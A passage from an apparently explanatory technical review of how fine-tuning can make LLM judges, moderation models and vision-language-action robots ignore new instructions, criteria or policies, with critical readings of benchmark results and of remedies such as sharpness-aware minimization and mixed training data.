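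Huang and colleagues then asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge only factual accuracy or only toxicity, and compared the results with those from the judges' original, general prompts. The judges' accuracy changed by about 4 points at most and was usually slightly lower with the specific prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the ability to understand general instructions.

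That claim is too strong for Auto-J, which did respond to some criteria. On a safety test, a prompt about safety raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. A judge may also have been able to pass the other tests without using the new criterion, since a factually wrong answer is usually worse by general standards too. Only cases where the new criterion and general standards favor different answers would show which one the judge was using.

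Clearer evidence is that JudgeLM and PandaLM ignored a request to explain before judging and kept their original output format. Huang and colleagues describe such judges as task-specific classifiers, and they trained some new ones to support this. A classifier that cannot write text and is about a twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B reached 81.3% accuracy on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a judge based on Vicuna. The two also agreed with each other more than either did with GPT-4. A judge can therefore do well on the usual test without following instructions, but this doesn't show that every judge has lost the ability to follow them.

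None of these comparisons isolates fine-tuning as the cause. Huang and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much stronger models, rather than with Vicuna or Llama 2 before judge training. PandaLM started from the original LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning and so had little ability to follow instructions to begin with.

Even a judge with no task training can fail to respond to new criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge answers to health questions. They took 1,000 conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians and had another model reverse the meaning of the criteria. The judge's verdict should then have flipped between "satisfied" and "violated", but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

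Even these changes may not be responses to the new criteria. On Gemma's answers, about 91% of all the verdicts were "violated" (calculated from the published counts). If the judge had given verdicts at random in those proportions, the two verdicts in a pair would have differed in

$$
2 \times 0.092 \times 0.908 \approx 16.7\%
$$

of cases. The same calculation for Llama's answers gives about 31%. Both figures are almost exactly what Bagaria and colleagues observed.

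However, a repeated verdict isn't always a mistake. For example, if one criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and the reversed criterion requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose violates both.

The judge was also poor at telling whether an answer met a criterion. In a separate test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. If a judge often can't do this task, we can learn little from its verdicts about whether it is following a new criterion. A similar flip rate in a fine-tuned judge would therefore not be evidence that fine-tuning had done harm.

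*CompassJudger-1* (2024) attributes the trouble most judges have with unfamiliar kinds of evaluation largely to rigid response patterns. Its training data includes comparisons, single scores and written critiques, which should make a fixed pattern less useful.

Huang and colleagues instead suggest working around the problem by sending GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the judge seems least reliable. They estimate reliability by comparing how certain the judge and the initial model are of their outputs. This raised JudgeLM's accuracy on the safety test from 82.8% to 96.4%. Sending a random half would have given about 91%, so the method seems to pick out many of the cases the judge handles badly.

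### Moderation models and new rules

A moderation model decides whether a message breaks a set of rules. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma learned fixed lists of prohibited content, and *LPG* (2026) describes them as unable to adapt to custom policies. Other models read the policy from the prompt, so in principle a company can change its rules without retraining the model.

Moderation models can have the same problem as the hardwired film-review classifier. According to *SingGuard* (2026), models trained on fixed rules often learn a shortcut from the content to a label such as "unsafe", so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict.

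SingGuard's training data includes the same content under different policies, relabelled for each one. The developers also vary the order of the rules, the length of the prompt and the category names, and add rules from outside the original list. Combining contrasting instructions with variations that shouldn't matter is a sensible response to the problem with the translation models, which learned to control formality only under familiar wordings.

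*LPG* tests the same ability. For 30% of the examples originally labelled unsafe, the researchers delete every rule that the content breaks and change the correct answer to "safe". A model that judges the content by its old standards will keep answering "unsafe". It could still have high overall accuracy, so its score on the changed examples matters most.

*DynaGuard* (2025) presents a moderation model that reads policies written by the user, and tests it on rules very unlike ordinary moderation rules. The researchers gave it IFEval's instructions as policies, and it checked answers written by another model, Ministral-8B. When DynaGuard found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. The pair scored 63.8% on IFEval, which the researchers report as an improvement, and they say no other moderation model they tested could handle the unfamiliar policies. The score only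 indirectly measures how well DynaGuard judges new rules, because it also depends on Ministral's ability to write and correct the answers.

These results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. The best evidence for that effect is still the cyber-harm classifier that wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the user was French, because the same model would have answered correctly before training.

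### Robots that repeat the old task

Many recent robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command into movements. Developers usually take a model trained on images and text, train it further on data from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. They often test the result on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only by small changes in the objects' starting positions, so a robot can often succeed by recognising the scene and repeating the movements it learned there.

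*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reworded the commands for ten such models. Success fell by an average of 25.3 points, but the drop ranged from 14 points for one version of OpenVLA-OFT to 50 for the older OpenVLA. The paper calls the models largely insensitive to language because most other changes, such as moving the camera, did more harm, but a 25-point loss is still large.

To find out why OpenVLA-OFT handled reworded commands comparatively well, the researchers removed the command. Its success barely changed on tasks that involve picking up a particular object, but fell clearly on longer tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT's robustness to rewording on the object tasks therefore came at least partly from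 ignoring the command.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also tested paraphrases separately from changed tasks, and the models nearly always failed when the task changed. In one demonstration, the robot made almost the same movements when the command to put salad dressing in a basket was replaced with "xxx". When the dressing was missing, it reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

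A robot that fails at a new task may have understood the command but lacked the necessary movements. Repeating the old task is stronger evidence that it ignored the command. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found this repetition even when the new commands were feasible in the familiar scenes.

Whether a robot follows its command seems to depend on whether it needed the command in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) swaps one task's command for another's within different groups of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT followed the swapped commands in a group where the same scene can come with ten different goals, so the command is the only cue to the task. It ignored them in a group where the goal is always the same and the layout identifies the task. Similarly, in the language-tag experiments, varied tags protected instruction-following only when the model needed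 them to produce the right answer.

Another model, π0, depended on its commands much more. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0's average success on LIBERO was only 26% when every command was replaced with a generic one such as "do something", and 2% on the tasks with one scene and many goals. With normal commands, it averaged 94% in Fei and colleagues' tests. So π0 wasn't simply repeating whatever the scene suggested. But these results don't show that it understood new commands, because a conditionalized robot could also fail when its usual command was missing.

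Tests that reword robots' instructions also give conflicting results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the results depended on how the test's designers changed the wording, and warns against combining them into a single score for language robustness.

### Was fine-tuning the cause?

*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of fine-tuning. Zhang and Bisk examined how the model π0.5 represented everyday objects at different stages of training. In the original image-and-text model, and after general robot training, objects of the same kind formed clear clusters. Standard fine-tuning on LIBERO disrupted these clusters. But they judged this from plots and didn't measure how well the robot followed changed commands before the fine-tuning.

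They also kept the demonstrations the same and changed only the training method. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes don't raise the loss much. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$
\hat{\epsilon} = \rho \, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad
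\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta + \hat{\epsilon})
$$

Zhang and Bisk hoped that this would preserve more of what the model had learned before.

| Fine-tuning method | Success on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks | Change on the original tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 26% | – |
| LoRA | 29.7% | −8.1 |
| Lower learning rate | 35.6% | −1.4 |
| Lower learning rate and weight decay | 37.7% | −1.4 |
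| Lower learning rate and SAM | 42.2% | −1.1 |

(The first figure is calculated from the 16-point gain that Zhang and Bisk report.)

The demonstrations were identical, so the training method must have affected how well the robot followed new commands. More than half of the improvement came from lowering the learning rate, which also reduced hardwiring in Qwen3-235B. Weight decay helped slightly here, which is more evidence that it is not a general cause of hardwiring.

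SAM also helped on a real robot. Zhang and Bisk recorded 50 demonstrations of a single task for each of five layouts of household objects. When they asked the robot for a different object, it succeeded 13.8% of the time after standard fine-tuning and 36.3% after SAM, but SAM roughly doubles the computation required.

### Mixing image and text data into robot training

Some developers mix general data, such as questions about images, into robot training, hoping to preserve the model's understanding of language. There is no agreed ratio for this either. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) reports giving the two kinds of data equal weight, while *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports using nine parts robot data to one part general data.

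The Qwen robot model succeeded 72.2% of the time on a test that pairs similar scenes with different commands, such as pressing a stapler or moving it onto a coloured pad. π0.5 succeeded 49.6% of the time after being fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Mixing general data into training can't alone explain the gap, because π0.5's earlier training also included general data, and the two differ in their starting model, earlier robot data and how they represent movements.

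A controlled test had a negative result. In Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), the robot reads a multiple-choice question and has to pick up the block that stands for the right answer. To separate understanding from the ability to grasp, Yu and colleagues calculate

$$
\text{nSG} = \frac{\text{TSR}/\text{GSR} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}
$$

where TSR is the share of attempts in which the robot grasps the correct block, GSR the share in which it grasps any block, and $N$ the number of choices. A score of 0 means that the robot chooses no better than chance, and 1 means that it always chooses correctly. On four-choice maths word problems, π0 always grasped a block but chose the right one only 25.8% of the time, so its score was about 0.01.

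Yu and colleagues added questions about images to the fine-tuning data of another model, QwenGR00T. Its average success rate fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, with a drop on all six versions of the test. Random choice would have given about 17%, so the model hadn't learned to use the test's questions even without the extra data. This is good evidence that general data didn't create a link between language and action, but weaker evidence about whether such data can preserve a working link.

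This result also complicates the case for training on contrasting examples. Throughout training, the correct block depended on the question, and the models could not identify it from its position or letter. Most of them still chose the correct block no more often than chance. Training data that require the model to use the instruction may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write out its reasoning before moving, which raised average success to 16.0%. They then looked at arithmetic problems on which this robot had grasped a block but failed the task. In about 90% of these failures, the written reasoning identified the correct block but the robot picked up another one, so its movements didn't depend reliably on the model's solution.

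Contrasting commands have worked better elsewhere. In *CAST*, image-and-text models wrote the added commands and actions, and training on them doubled the success rate in navigation tests across three indoor and outdoor environments, compared with training on the original data. There is plenty of room for more variety, since *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training sets were linguistically unique. But adding variety can also reduce success on the original tasks. Zhang and Bisk list a version of π0.5 trained on contrasting commands that scored 7.4 points lower than the standard model on the original LIBERO tasks.
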